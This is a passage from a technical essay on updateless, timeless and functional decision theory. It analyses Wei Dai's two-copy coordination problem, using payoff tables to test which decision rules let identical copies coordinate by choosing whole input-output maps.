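Since a UDT1.1 agent chooses its map without using its input, the designer has to decide what belongs in the input. In Dai's story, Omega tells the copy its number before explaining the game. The reader who thought that a copy could choose only the value at 1 worried that by the time the copy hears the rules, it might be too late to ignore the number, especially if seeing it had changed the agent's preferences. He imagined a version in which Omega terminates copy 1 if the letters match and copy 2 if they don't. An agent that hasn't looked at its number has little reason to prefer any map, since every map kills exactly one copy. If the copies know their numbers and care about their own survival, copy 1 wants the letters to differ and copy 2 wants them to match. The reader said he would choose at random, so that his other copy couldn't take advantage of him.

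His correspondent asked him to picture an agent that stores the input unread in an external memory, chooses a map, and only then reads the input. If reading it would change the agent's preferences, the agent has even more reason to choose the map beforehand, while it still has the preferences it wants to act on. He added that the agent follows the map because that is what its program does, not because anything forces it to. The two agreed to define the input as all the information the agent has not yet received or processed, and to count everything else as part of its program.

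This definition causes trouble in Dai's problem. If copy 1 has already processed its number, the number becomes part of its program, so the two copies no longer run the same program. Copy 1's list of maps also shrinks to two entries, "return A" and "return B", and choosing between those is the same as using UDT1. A designer would do better to treat everything that differs between the copies as input, regardless of when it arrived, and to let the calculation use what they share. Another contributor to these debates described UDT similarly, as bringing the agents back to a shared state of knowledge, letting them all arrive at one strategy, and then giving each agent its own extra information. With this approach, the order of Omega's sentences doesn't matter, provided the program can do the calculation without the number.

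Dai uses a stricter convention, in which a UDT agent's input is its entire memory and current perceptions, including Omega's explanation of the rules. The agent therefore can't use the rules to choose its map. The map must already cover this game and every other situation the agent might meet, and the number of possible maps grows exponentially with the number of inputs. *UDT1.01*, a post from a series on turning UDT into a workable algorithm, objects that such an agent still takes in a massive amount of data about its environment, and that this data is in the problem description from the start, with no explanation of where it came from. Soares and Fallenstein leave the matter open and assume that the agent's observations can somehow be identified.

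One contributor argued that strategies should be programs rather than maps, because a strategy can be interactive, with the environment preparing each new input based on the agent's previous output. The reply was that the input already includes everything the agent remembers, so a map can give a separate output for every history. If Dai's copies played two rounds, the input in the first round might be "1", and in the second "1, returned A, won $10". The objector accepted that this works. But a map must then cover every possible memory, and if there is no limit on how long a memory can be, there are infinitely many maps. An agent that evaluates them one at a time would never finish, and there may be no best map.

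### Earlier proposals to choose by plan

Philosophers had proposed choosing whole plans before Dai did. Soares and Fallenstein cite David Gauthier, who in 1994 advocated making decisions by selecting a global policy. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne applied the idea to an infinite decision problem in 2004, and in 2010 Christopher Meacham proposed a decision procedure similar to Dai's. Dai's own colleagues have not always adopted the idea. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* calls it mystifying that the published version of functional decision theory went back to the form of UDT1.

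Soares and Fallenstein argue for choosing by policy with a blackmail problem. A researcher who can predict an AI agent's behaviour builds a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. The agent can stop the virus only by paying $100 million, and the researcher releases it only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, because $100 million is less than $150 million. An agent that compares whole policies chooses to refuse. Paying when blackmailed costs $100 million, while refusing costs nothing because the researcher would never release the virus.

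They treat policy selection as one of two ideas behind UDT, the other being that the agent should reason as if it were setting the output of its algorithm everywhere the algorithm runs. Dai's problem shows why a designer needs both. Suppose that copy 1 lists all four maps but, like a CDT agent, treats copy 2's letter as fixed, with probability *q* of being A. Then *f*₁ and *f*₃ are both worth 10(1 − *q*) dollars, because both make copy 1 return A, so the agent can't tell a winning map from a losing one. Listing the maps helps only if the agent evaluates *f*₃ by supposing that both copies follow it. A CDT agent could suppose this if it chose its map before Omega copied it, since its choice would then cause what both copies do.

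Philosophers have also asked whether an agent that has chosen a good plan can rationally carry it out. Wolfgang Schwarz calls a plan rationally choosable if choosing it would be rational when the options are whole plans, and rationally implementable if the agent could rationally do what the plan requires at each point. He describes a case in which an attractive form of CDT allows an agent to choose a plan that it can't rationally implement.

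Dai's copies don't face this conflict. If copy 1 expects copy 2 to follow *f*₃ and return B, its best choice is to return A. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* extends the point to every game in which all players have the same utility function. The best joint plan is then a Nash equilibrium, because a player who gained by departing from it would raise the shared payoff, which is already at its maximum. As one commenter noted, the plan may not be the best choice for a player whose partners don't follow it.

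Counterfactual mugging does produce the conflict. Before the toss, the best plan is to pay the $100 on heads, but an agent that sees heads and updates on it would rather keep the money. A UDT1.1 agent pays because, once it has chosen its map, it only looks up the output for heads and doesn't reconsider the plan.

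## Trying to repair output-by-output choice without maps

In UDT1.1, each copy chooses a map that settles what both copies will do, though it only has to return one letter itself. Vladimir Nesov thought each copy could choose its own output without a whole map, treating the other copy as part of its environment. He argued the point with Dai and McAllister in the comments on McAllister's post *UDT agents as deontologists*. Dai answered that UDT1 already worked this way, and that he had given it up because of the two-copy problem.

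Nesov thought Dai was wrong to use symmetry to get from "A here implies B there" to "B here implies A there". Copy 1 will return only one letter. If it returns A, then "copy 1 returns B" is false and implies anything, so the second implication holds whether or not the first does. In practice, the agent has probabilities for such statements, which depend on what it can work out with limited resources. Nesov saw no reason why these should be the same for copy 1 as for copy 2.

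Dai replied that something in the algorithm would have to treat the two cases differently, and that he could find nothing in UDT1 that did. Nesov answered that the difference was hidden in the mathematical intuition, and McAllister then tried to write down such an intuition.

### An intuition built to win

McAllister labels the four possible histories E, F, G and H, which are AA, AB, BA and BB in the notation used so far. He looked for a function $M$ that would make a plain UDT1 agent win, and found one that is certain about everything:

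| | If it returns A | If it returns B | So it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 expects | AB, worth $10 | BB, worth $0 | A |
| Copy 2 expects | AA, worth $0 | AB, worth $10 | B |

The copies return different letters and collect the money. McAllister pointed out that the predictions also make sense for the letters the copies don't return. If someone forced copy 1 to return B and changed nothing else, copy 2 would still return B, and the result would be BB, as copy 1 expected.

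Nesov called this cheating because anyone free to pick $M$ can make a UDT1 agent do anything. The same method would "prove" that some agent makes the worst possible choice. McAllister said he was offering only an existence proof that some UDT1 agents win Dai's game, so a designer doesn't have to move to UDT1.1 to find a winner.

Both were right, but a designer needs more than McAllister had shown. Someone who writes this $M$ must already know that copy 1 should return A and copy 2 should return B, and could have written that into the program directly. Later in the exchange, the two men agreed that a repair that keeps UDT1 should come with a theory that requires anyone who follows it to build one of the winning agents. Nesov added that the criteria for a good intuition shouldn't be specific to one game.

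### McAllister's three conditions

McAllister's second attempt was to state conditions that don't mention the right answer, and then to see which functions met them. He kept the basic requirements on $M$ and added three more:

- **Certainty.** For each input and output, $M$ gives all the probability to one history.
- **Accuracy.** An agent that expects a certain utility from the output it returns really gets that utility.
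- **Counterfactual accuracy.** Suppose we interfered with the program so that it returned a different output on one input, and left its outputs on all other inputs alone. $M$ must correctly predict the history that would result.

He then went through the possibilities, starting with what copy 1 expects. In one case, the second of the two Dai had considered, copy 1 expects copy 2 to return the opposite of whatever letter copy 1 returns. $M$ then assigns probability 1 to AB if copy 1 returns A, and to BA if it returns B. Both outcomes are worth $10, so copy 1 has to break a tie.

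Suppose copy 1 breaks the tie in favour of A. Copy 2's predictions can then be correct only if it expects AA from returning A and AB from returning B, so copy 2 returns B. The copies win, and copy 1 gets the $10 it expected, so $M$ passes the accuracy test. But copy 1 also predicted that returning B would lead to BA. Since copy 2 returns B, forcing copy 1 to return B would have led to BB. The function therefore fails the third condition, and McAllister rejects it. If copy 1 breaks the tie in favour of B, the function fails in the same way, with A and B swapped.

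The other cases take less work:

| If copy 1 returns A, it expects copy 2 to return | If copy 1 returns B, it expects copy 2 to return | Copy 1 returns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | A | passes, and the copies get AB |
| B | A | either (a tie) | fails counterfactual accuracy |
| A | B | either (a tie) | fails accuracy, because copy 1 expects $0 and gets $10 |
| A | A | B | passes, and the copies get BA |

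Only two functions meet the conditions, and both win. The first is the one McAllister started with. The two middle rows are the two implications Dai considered, and the conditions rule out both, which confirms his conclusion that neither could be right.

### What the conditions really select

A shorter argument gives the same result and shows why it holds. Accuracy requires copy 1 to expect copy 2's actual letter if copy 1 returns the letter it does return, and counterfactual accuracy requires the same expectation if copy 1 returns the other letter. The same goes for copy 2. So each copy treats the other's letter as known and unaffected by its own choice, and picks the best reply. The conditions therefore accept exactly the Nash equilibria in which neither copy randomises, apart from some that depend on how the agent breaks ties.

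Dai's game has two such equilibria, AB and BA, and both pay the full $10. The conditions look so successful because this game has no bad equilibrium for them to allow.

The coin problem does have a function $M$ that meets all three conditions. Suppose $M$ assigns probability 1 to the agent picking $10 on the other face, whatever it picks on the face it sees. The agent then picks $10 on both faces and receives the $10 it expected. If we forced it to pick $20 on heads, the answers would differ and it would get nothing, as $M$ predicts. The function that assigns probability 1 to $20 instead also meets the conditions.

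So the conditions don't meet the standard McAllister and Nesov agreed on, because a builder who follows them could build either agent. McAllister had suggested that a builder left with several functions could take the first in alphabetical order, much as UDT1.1 breaks ties. That works in Dai's game, where the remaining functions are equally good. In the coin problem, it gives the better agent only if the $20 function comes first. The builder could instead compare the remaining functions by what they pay, but each corresponds to a map, so this would be choosing a map after all.

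With more inputs, even agents that earn nothing can pass. In the die version, the agent earns nothing unless all six answers agree. Suppose it breaks ties towards $10 on odd faces and $20 on even ones, and is certain that it answers this way. Whichever face it sees, the other five answers disagree, so both options are worth nothing. It therefore breaks the tie as it predicted, and all its predictions are correct. A tie-breaking rule that depends on the input could let UDT1 succeed in Dai's game, but here UDT1 earns nothing with it.

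This weakness is general. *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* gives a similar result for agents that act without any memory of earlier steps. The test there is whether each action is the best one by causal reasoning, given suitable beliefs about which situation the agent is in. Every best map passes this test, but so do some maps that are not the best.

### McAllister's own doubts

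McAllister didn't expect his conditions to generalise. He thought other problems would need something far subtler than counterfactual accuracy, and said he wouldn't be surprised by a game in which counterfactual accuracy excluded every winning UDT1 agent.

Whether such a game exists depends on what we imagine changing. Suppose we change the program's output on one input wherever it runs, including inside Omega's predictions. Then, in a common-payoff game without chance, at least one best map always passes if the agent breaks ties by a fixed order. No single change can improve on a best map, because it already gets the highest possible payoff. If the tie-breaking rule prefers a different output with the same payoff, we can switch to it and still have a best map. This switching must end, because each switch moves to an output earlier in the order.

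Now suppose we change only one run of the program. Counterfactual mugging is then a game of the kind McAllister feared. If an agent pays the $100 on heads and we change only the run in which Omega asks for the money, Omega's prediction, a separate run, stays the same. To satisfy the condition, $M$ must therefore imply that the agent could refuse, keep its $100 and still collect $10,000 on tails. An agent that expects this refuses, so no agent that pays can meet the condition. McAllister's wording fits either reading, since his first attempt refers to changing one run and the condition itself refers to what the algorithm returns on an input.

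### A slight tilt

Nesov objected to the certainty as well. He asked which of the two surviving functions the agent would have, and argued that if nothing favours one over the other, the agent shouldn't be certain of either. To be certain, the mathematical intuition would need to deduce what the other copy does, and he couldn't see how anyone could deduce that from the statement of the problem. The designer also picks a general algorithm that produces the probabilities, rather than setting them separately for each game.

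He then suggested in passing that an uncertain intuition might still contain information that slightly favors one option, and that this might be enough to solve the coordination problem. This idea is more promising than McAllister's conditions.

It is enough, if the tilt has the right form. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the program returns A on input 1, and $p_2$ the probability that it returns A on input 2. Suppose both copies hold these beliefs, and neither thinks its own choice affects the other's. Then

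$$EU_1(A) = 10(1 - p_2) \qquad EU_1(B) = 10\,p_2$$

$$EU_2(A) = 10(1 - p_1) \qquad EU_2(B) = 10\,p_1$$

Suppose $p_1$ is 0.51 and $p_2$ is 0.49, so 1 probably yields A and 2 probably yields B. Copy 1 values A at $5.10 and B at $4.90, so it returns A. Copy 2 values A at $4.90 and B at $5.10, so it returns B. Each does what the other thought slightly more likely, and they win. The belief is self-confirming, because if the copies think for longer and work out what each of them does, $p_1$ rises to 1 and $p_2$ falls to 0, and neither has a reason to change its letter.

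The tilt still determines the choice when there is some logical correlation. If the copies also think that they tend to match, whichever letter they choose, this lowers the values of A and B by the same amount.

But the copies win only if $p_1$ and $p_2$ lie on opposite sides of one half, which means the tilt must favour a different letter for each number. If it favours the same letter for both, they still get nothing.

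In other games, a self-confirming belief can keep the agent at a bad outcome. With the coin, an agent that starts by giving the other answer even odds of being $20 picks $20, since the threshold is one in three. With the die, the agent picks $10 if it gives each of the other five answers less than about a 47% chance of being $20. Starting at 46% instead of 50% is therefore enough to make it pick $10 on every face, and its belief then turns out to be correct.

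### Where the tilt could come from

The simplest source of the belief is the designer, who could write it into the program. Nesov's complaint about cheating would then apply again, since the designer would have chosen *f*₃ and recorded that choice as a probability.

A convention might supply it instead. One reader of Dai's original post said he had found himself pairing A with 1 and B with 2, as the start of a list running to Z and 26. Since the pairing had come to him unprompted, he thought it would probably come to his copy too, so he chose A. That belief is self-confirming. Another reader asked what he would do if the options were called "blegg" and "rube" and Omega might have listed them in a different order for the other copy. The same reader proposed sorting the players' labels and the options alphabetically and pairing them in order. That would work, but a rule that assigns an option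 to every player is a map.

The copies might also learn to coordinate. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* says that most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium have them play the game many times, in reality or in imagination, an approach known as fictitious play. In the simplest version, each player counts how often the other has made each choice and picks the best reply to that record. This doesn't help Dai's copies if they start out alike. With no record, both return A. Each has then seen A once, so both return B. Now the counts are level, and both return A again. They go on like this forever without winning, although each sees the other return A half the time. If they start with even a slight tilt in the right form, they win in every round, including the first. So repetition strengthens an existing tilt but doesn't create one.

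That leaves Nesov's own proposal, that the tilt arises from the details of how the program reasons about 1 and about 2. This is possible, since the numbers are different strings and a reasoner with limited resources may treat them differently. But both copies need the *same* tilt. In UDT1, copy 1 consults $M$ about input 1 and copy 2 consults it about input 2, and nothing in the theory requires the two answers to come from the same opinion. The natural way to guarantee this is for each copy to form an opinion about both numbers before it uses its own number. It would then be setting its input aside as a UDT1.1 agent does, but without ever checking whether the map it believes in is a good one.

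### Nesov's expectation of a local solution

Nesov accepted that choosing in advance solves Dai's problem. He thought an agent that has not yet received its input clearly controls both of the copies it will become, because what they both do comes from its decision about how to react to each input. But it was far from clear to him how a copy that has seen 1 could control a copy that has seen 2.

He still expected there to be a local solution, one that a copy could find after receiving its input. He reasoned that two agents that have never had anything in common could face the same coordination problem, and that we would expect it to have a solution in that case too. Such agents have no shared past in which to choose a map, so each must be able to find the solution from its own situation, and that solution ought to work for copies as well.

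The argument assumes that two such agents can coordinate, but there is little reason to expect this. People who coordinate with strangers usually rely on a shared convention, so they do have something in common. If two agents share no language, ordering or history, nothing favours AB over BA, and they may not be able to do better than tossing coins.

Nesov also sketched a possible local solution. The agent would decide only its present action, but to predict the outcome it would search for proofs that start by assuming a whole strategy. It would find the right strategies to assume by noticing that the two copies are the same program once their inputs are removed. He promised more detail if the idea worked out. This sketch still uses maps, as assumptions in the proofs. The more general problem, in which players with a common goal reason about each other, was still unsolved when *Buridan's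 ass in coordination games* appeared. That post listed it as the first step towards a theory of such games, before the case where the players want different things.

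## Testing timeless and functional decision theory on the problem

Nesov wanted a copy to find its letter after seeing its number, by working out what its own output implies. Timeless decision theory (TDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) aim to choose this way, so Dai's problem tests them directly. Dai thought the bug he had found in UDT1 probably existed in TDT too, but said he didn't understand TDT well enough to make a definite claim. He asked whether Yudkowsky or someone else could say if TDT solved the problem.

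### What a timeless agent chooses

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky begins his one-sentence version of TDT by saying that an agent should choose as though it controls the logical output of an abstract computation. TDT's answer to Dai's problem depends on which computation that is.

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) distinguishes computations from algorithms. An algorithm, such as "multiply by X", is a template with blanks for its inputs. A computation, such as 678 × 987, is an algorithm with every blank filled in, so it has only one output. He warns that confusing the two could lead to paradox, because the same algorithm can return different outputs on different inputs.

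The agent reasons with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from each node to the nodes it affects. Yudkowsky adds nodes for the outputs of abstract computations. If two distant calculators are working on the same sum, one such node represents the answer and has an arrow to each display. The calculators' shared physical history can't replace this node, because an observer who had inspected both machines completely but didn't know the answer would still expect the displays to match.

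A timeless agent puts its own decision in the diagram in the same way, as the output of the computation it is now running. It calculates the expected utility given each output the computation might return, and returns the best one. Yudkowsky describes the procedure in words and postpones the formal algorithm. He wanted to add steps related to ratifiability, the idea that an agent should choose only what it would still prefer after deciding on it.

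Yudkowsky doesn't apply the procedure to Dai's problem there, but the result follows from his definitions. An observation is one of the blanks that must be filled in to turn the agent's algorithm into a computation, so the program with 1 filled in and the program with 2 filled in are different computations. A copy that has seen 1 therefore chooses only the output of the first computation.

Yudkowsky's main restriction on what the agent may imagine is that the same computation must return the same result everywhere. This doesn't link two different computations, so copy 1 can consistently imagine copy 2 returning either letter. To choose between the letters, copy 1 needs probabilities for what copy 2 does. Yudkowsky leaves open how to assign probabilities to uncertain computations, so TDT has the same gap here as UDT1.

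### When the agent ignores the difference in input

Yudkowsky sometimes treats different inputs as making no practical difference. He imagines a predictor that wants to know what an agent called Andy will do in a room with green walls. The predictor simulates Andy in a million rooms of every colour except green, and finds that 999 Andys in 1,000 choose the same option. It can then be 99.9% confident that Andy will choose that option in the green room, because the colour has no bearing on his reasons.

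Yudkowsky considers two people, Mary and Norman, who each have to decide whether to chew gum. Mary asks what Mary should do and Norman asks what Norman should do, but if both replace the name with "I", they are asking the same question. He proposes to model the similarity between such people as a shared abstract computation.

Suppose that Dai's copies do the same and each asks, "Which letter should I return?" There is then one computation with one output, so both copies return A or both return B. Each letter is worth $0, so the copies get nothing however they break the tie. This is the same mistake as listing the maps under "my letter" and "the other copy's letter", since it leaves out the inputs, which are the only thing that could make the copies act differently.

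Yudkowsky expects the Andys to agree only if Andy doesn't know which colour marks the real one. If Andy knew, a small difference in what he saw could make a large difference to his thinking. This proviso suggests that Dai's copies shouldn't merge their computations, since they know that their numbers set them apart and that they need to differ. But the number affects what they do only if their program uses it, so a timeless agent can't tell whether the number is relevant until it has settled what its program does with it.

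One contributor thought TDT was a natural way to describe coordination between an agent's instances. He pictured them as separate decision-makers who agree on a strategy "off-stage" and then each carry it out in their own situation, though he admitted that how they agree remained unexplained. A critic replied that off-stage coordination needs a base theory and a privileged vantage point. UDT1.1 avoids this objection because each copy works out the whole input-output map for itself.

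Dai's suspicion was therefore sound, with the same qualification as for UDT1. A timeless agent would win the $10 if it had suitable probabilities, but the theory doesn't supply them.

### The published equation for FDT

FDT is easier to test because Yudkowsky and Soares give an equation for it:

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P, G, x) = \underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathtt{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P}, \underline{G}, \underline{x}) = a)\big)$$

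Here *P* is the agent's probability distribution, *x* is what it has observed, and *V* is the utility it receives. *G* is a graph of how changing one variable would affect the others, including variables that stand for the outputs of mathematical functions. The underlined expression names one of these variables, the node for FDT's output on *x*. The `do` operator, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality, sets a node to a value, recalculates everything its arrows lead to, and leaves the other nodes unchanged. The agent does this for each action *a* and returns the one with the highest expected utility.

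The equation differs from the one for causal decision theory (CDT) in two ways. An FDT agent sets a node for the output of its decision function, whereas a CDT agent sets a node for its physical action. An FDT agent also responds to an observation by switching to a different node, instead of updating its probabilities as a CDT agent does.

Yudkowsky and Soares show how the switching works in the transparent Newcomb problem. A predictor who is right 99% of the time presents two transparent boxes. One contains $1,000, and the other contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Otherwise the second box is empty. The agent sees that both are full.

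FDT has one node for its output on "full" and another for its output on "empty". Having seen "full", the agent sets the first node and leaves the second at its prior probability, *q*, of taking both boxes. If it leaves the $1,000 behind, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw this and the agent gets $1,000,000. Otherwise the box is empty, and the agent gets $1,000 with probability *q*. Taking both boxes gives a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of facing an empty box:

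$$EU(\text{leave the } \$1{,}000) = 990{,}000 + 10q$$

$$EU(\text{take both}) = 10{,}010 + 990q$$

The agent leaves the $1,000 behind. Its belief about the other node hardly affects this choice, because leaving the money is better by at least $979,010 for any *q*. That belief matters much more in Dai's problem.

### Three ways to link the nodes

The two copies have the same *P* and *G*, so their nodes differ only in the input. $N_1$ is FDT's output on input 1, and $N_2$ is its output on input 2. Copy 1 sets $N_1$, copy 2 sets $N_2$, and each gets $10 if the values differ. The equation doesn't determine a choice until *G* specifies how setting one node affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares don't work through a case like this, but we can apply their equation to three simple graphs.

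Suppose first that the nodes are independent. When copy 1 sets $N_1$, $N_2$ keeps its prior probability $p_2$ of being A. Likewise, when copy 2 sets $N_2$, $N_1$ keeps its prior probability $p_1$ of being A. As in Nesov's slight tilt, the copies win only if $p_1$ and $p_2$ lie on opposite sides of one half. With $p_1 = 0.7$ and $p_2 = 0.4$, copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B. With both at 0.4, both copies return A, so they lose.

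The other two graphs reproduce the two implications that Dai considered for UDT1. Both letters are worth $0 in the graph where the nodes are always equal and $10 in the graph where they are always opposite. The letters tie in each graph, so a tie-breaking rule that ignores the number makes both copies choose A.

| Nodes in the graph | Copy 1's value for A | Copy 1's value for B | Letters returned | Each copy gets |
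|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $10(1 − $p_2$) | $10$p_2$ | depend on $p_1$ and $p_2$ | $10 or $0 |
| Always equal | $0 | $0 | A and A | $0 |
| Always opposite | $10 | $10 | A and A | $0 |

Pearl's graphs don't allow loops, so a designer can't draw arrows both from $N_1$ to $N_2$ and back. To link the nodes in both directions, the designer has to treat them as a single node that fixes both letters. Drawing an arrow in only one direction changes the result. Suppose the nodes are opposite and the arrow runs from $N_1$ to $N_2$. Copy 1 values both letters at $10 and returns A. Copy 2 sets the node at the end of the arrow, so it treats copy 1's letter as fixed. If it gives a 90% chance to copy 1 returning A, it values B at $9 and A at $1, and returns B. The copies win because the arrow makes copy 1 a leader and copy 2 a follower.

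The designer would need a reason for choosing that direction. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from an agent's computation to a predictor's imperfect simulation of it, because changing the agent would change the simulation, but changing the simulation would not change the agent. He calls even this reasoning somewhat ad hoc. Neither of Dai's copies is a simulation of the other, so there is no reason to prefer either direction.

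The designer also can't rely on choosing whichever graph is accurate. With the tie-breaking rule above, the "always equal" graph correctly predicts that both copies return A and get nothing. Yudkowsky argues that a timeless agent can test its predictions by trying the other option once, out of curiosity. But if only copy 1 is curious, it returns B and wins $10, which contradicts the graph. If the program makes both copies curious, both return B and get nothing, as the graph predicts. So the test can't show which link is right until we decide whether the experiment applies to one input or both.

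Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, raises the general difficulty in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose FDT returns B on one problem and we imagine it returning A instead. Schwarz asks whether we may hold fixed what it returns on a different problem. If we may not, he says, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different kind of problem. Both answers cause trouble in Dai's problem. If copy 1 holds copy 2's output fixed, it has only its prior beliefs to go on. If it lets the output vary, it needs to know how, and the two symmetrical ways of varying it both lead to a tie.

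FDT requires the graph as an input, but Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no account of how to construct it. They call finding one perhaps the largest open problem in the study of the theory. A solution might not help here, because the copies return the same letter if the correct graph treats the numbers 1 and 2 alike and gives the two nodes the same prior.

### The version with maps

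In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they prefer a version of FDT in which agents compare whole input-output maps instead of single actions. They add that this makes a difference in certain multi-agent dilemmas but not in the ones they discuss. This partly answers the complaint that FDT had gone back to the form of UDT1, since they knew about the map version and left it out of their equation for FDT.

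They don't write out the preferred version. For Dai's problem, a natural way to do so is

$$f^{*} = \underset{f}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathtt{do}(N_1 = f(1),\; N_2 = f(2))\big)$$

after which each copy returns what $f^{*}$ assigns to its number. This has the same form as McAllister's formula for UDT1.1, with the `do` operator in place of the mathematical intuition.

Setting both nodes at once makes any arrow between them irrelevant, because the operator replaces the value the arrow would have produced. The four maps are worth $0, $0, $10 and $10 whether the nodes were independent, equal or opposite, and whatever $p_1$ and $p_2$ were. The agent no longer needs to know how its output on 1 is related to its output on 2, but it still needs to know that the other copy is running the same function. With a shared tie-breaking rule, both copies choose *f*₃ and get $10, as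 they do under UDT1.1.

This works only if the graph has two nodes. If the designer merged them into one node that gives both copies the same letter, as with Mary and Norman, the agent can represent only *f*₁ and *f*₂, and comparing maps doesn't help.

Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a variant much like UDT1.1. The agent considers a set of decision functions, asks how much utility it would get by implementing each one instead of its own, and then imitates the best. They were looking for a way to avoid imagining that a function returns something it doesn't, which is logically impossible, but concluded that this variant doesn't avoid it. In Newcomb's problem, the agent has to imagine that its predictor also predicts the new function, which raises the same difficulty. In Dai's problem, it has to imagine the other copy imitating the same function. Choosing a map therefore removes the need to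 link outputs on different inputs, but the agent still has to link two runs of one program.

### Judging from the prior and choosing a whole map

UDT1.1 differs from ordinary decision theories because it judges options by the prior and chooses whole input-output maps. People often treat these two features as one idea. For example, LessWrong's article on UDT defines the optimal agent as the one with the best mapping from observations to actions, as estimated by its prior beliefs, and distinguishes UDT1 from UDT1.1 only later.

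Dai's problem separates them, because a copy does no worse by updating on its number. The possible courses of events are AA, AB, BA and BB, and exactly one copy sees 1 in each, so seeing 1 doesn't change their probabilities. It does tell the copy which one it is, but that doesn't affect what the copy wants, because both copies always receive the same amount. An agent that updated on its number and then compared maps would still value them at $0, $0, $10 and $10, and would win.

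In the transparent Newcomb problem, by contrast, updating on the observation changes the choice. An agent that updates on seeing a full box is certain that the $1,000,000 is there. It takes both boxes even if it compares whole maps, because each map that outputs "take both" looks $1,000 better than the corresponding map that doesn't. An agent that judges from the prior takes only the full box, whether it chooses a map or a single output.

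| | Chooses the output for the input received | Chooses a whole map |
|---|---|---|
| **Judges from the prior** | UDT1 and the printed FDT equation. Transparent Newcomb: leaves the $1,000. Dai's problem: can get $0. | UDT1.1 and the preferred FDT. Transparent Newcomb: leaves the $1,000. Dai's problem: gets $10. |
| **Updates on the input** | Ordinary evidential and causal agents. Transparent Newcomb: takes both boxes. Dai's problem: can get $0. | An agent that updates, then compares maps that both copies would follow. Transparent Newcomb: takes both boxes. Dai's problem: gets $10. |

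The rows differ only on the transparent Newcomb problem, and the columns differ only on Dai's problem. A designer who tested a rule on just one of these problems would learn nothing about the feature that the other one tests.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, sort decision theories in a way that runs the two features together. In their graphs, *D* is the agent's decision and $\tilde{D}$ is its decision rule, which fixes what it would do on each observation. Their "updateful" theories choose *D* and condition on what the agent has observed. Their "updateless" theories choose $\tilde{D}$ and don't condition on it. Each kind can be evidential, causal or functional, which makes six theories. For example, an evidential agent calculates

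$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid D, \mathit{Obs}] \;\text{ if updateful}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[U \mid \tilde{D}] \;\text{ if updateless}.$$

UDT1 doesn't fit this scheme, because it ignores the observation when judging outcomes but still chooses a single output. MacDermott and colleagues noticed that the printed FDT equation does the same. They say in a footnote that this shouldn't be confused with updatefulness, and for simplicity they treat FDT as choosing the whole rule.

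They used only two categories because they found it somewhat difficult to construct a reasonable problem in which an agent that conditions on its observation would act differently by choosing a rule instead of an action. Dai's problem is an example of such a problem. Given that copy 1 has seen 1 and follows *f*₃, copy 2 almost certainly follows *f*₃ too, and the payoff is $10. Given only that copy 1 has seen 1 and returns A, the payoff depends on what copy 1 believes about copy 2.

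Such cases are easy to miss in their models, which cover only settings with a single decision variable. They also note that updatelessness makes no difference when an agent plays against its twin in a normal-form game, where each player makes one choice without observing anything. Dai's problem has no numbers in that form, so two deterministic copies of one program cannot return different letters.

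Applied to Dai's problem with a shared tie-breaking rule, their six theories give these results:

| | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Updateful** | depends on beliefs | depends on beliefs | depends on the graph |
| **Updateless** | $10 | depends on beliefs | $10 |

The updateless causal agent isn't guaranteed to succeed, and neither is the CDT agent that listed all four maps but treated copy 2's letter as fixed. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about the twin prisoner's dilemma, where choosing a policy isn't enough for cooperation if the agent uses an ordinary physical model of causation.

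### What causal and evidential copies do

The entries marked "depends on beliefs" cover a wide range of behaviour. Suppose both copies start with the same probabilities for the four courses of events. An evidential copy updates them on its own letter, and a causal copy doesn't.

If AB has a probability of 40% and the other three maps have 20% each, copy 1 does better by returning A under both the evidential calculation (about $6.67 for A and $5 for B) and the causal one ($6 for A and $4 for B). The values are reversed for copy 2, so it returns B, and the copies win.

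Now suppose AA has a probability of 10% and the other three outcomes have 30% each. For copy 1, the evidential calculation gives $7.50 for A and $5 for B, while the causal one again gives $6 and $4. The values are the same for copy 2, so both return A and get nothing. They both chose A because they thought it unlikely that both would return it.

Evidential copies can also lose when they predict the outcome correctly. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formulation, an evidential agent doesn't consider actions to which it gives a probability of zero, since it can't condition on them. If each copy is certain that both will return A, then A is the only option they consider. They return it and receive the $0 they expected. A causal copy with the same belief would return B, since it can still consider what would happen if it did. But the other copy would do the same, so they would match on B.

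If causal copies hold the same belief about each other, the belief can be accurate only if they randomise. Let *p* be the probability that each copy gives to the other returning A. If *p* is below one half, both return A, so *p* should have been 1. If it is above one half, both return B, so it should have been 0. At one half, each letter has an expected payoff of $5. A fixed tie-breaking rule would then make both copies return the same letter, so the belief would be false. If each copy tosses its own fair coin instead, the belief is true and the copies expect $5.

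## When separate choices are enough

In Dai's problem, copies that use causal decision theory and toss fair coins are in a Nash equilibrium with an expected payoff of $5. The maps *f*₃ and *f*₄ are also equilibria, and they pay $10.

Any decision problem with several inputs can be treated as a common-payoff game. Each input is a player who chooses the output for that input, and every player has the agent's own utility. A map is then one choice from each player. Because the players share a payoff, the best map is always an equilibrium, but an equilibrium may be worse than the best map, like the coin tosses here or the answer of $10 on both faces in the coin problem.

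In some problems, though, every equilibrium is as good as the best map. The agent can then choose its outputs one at a time, without searching through every map.

### Teams in economics

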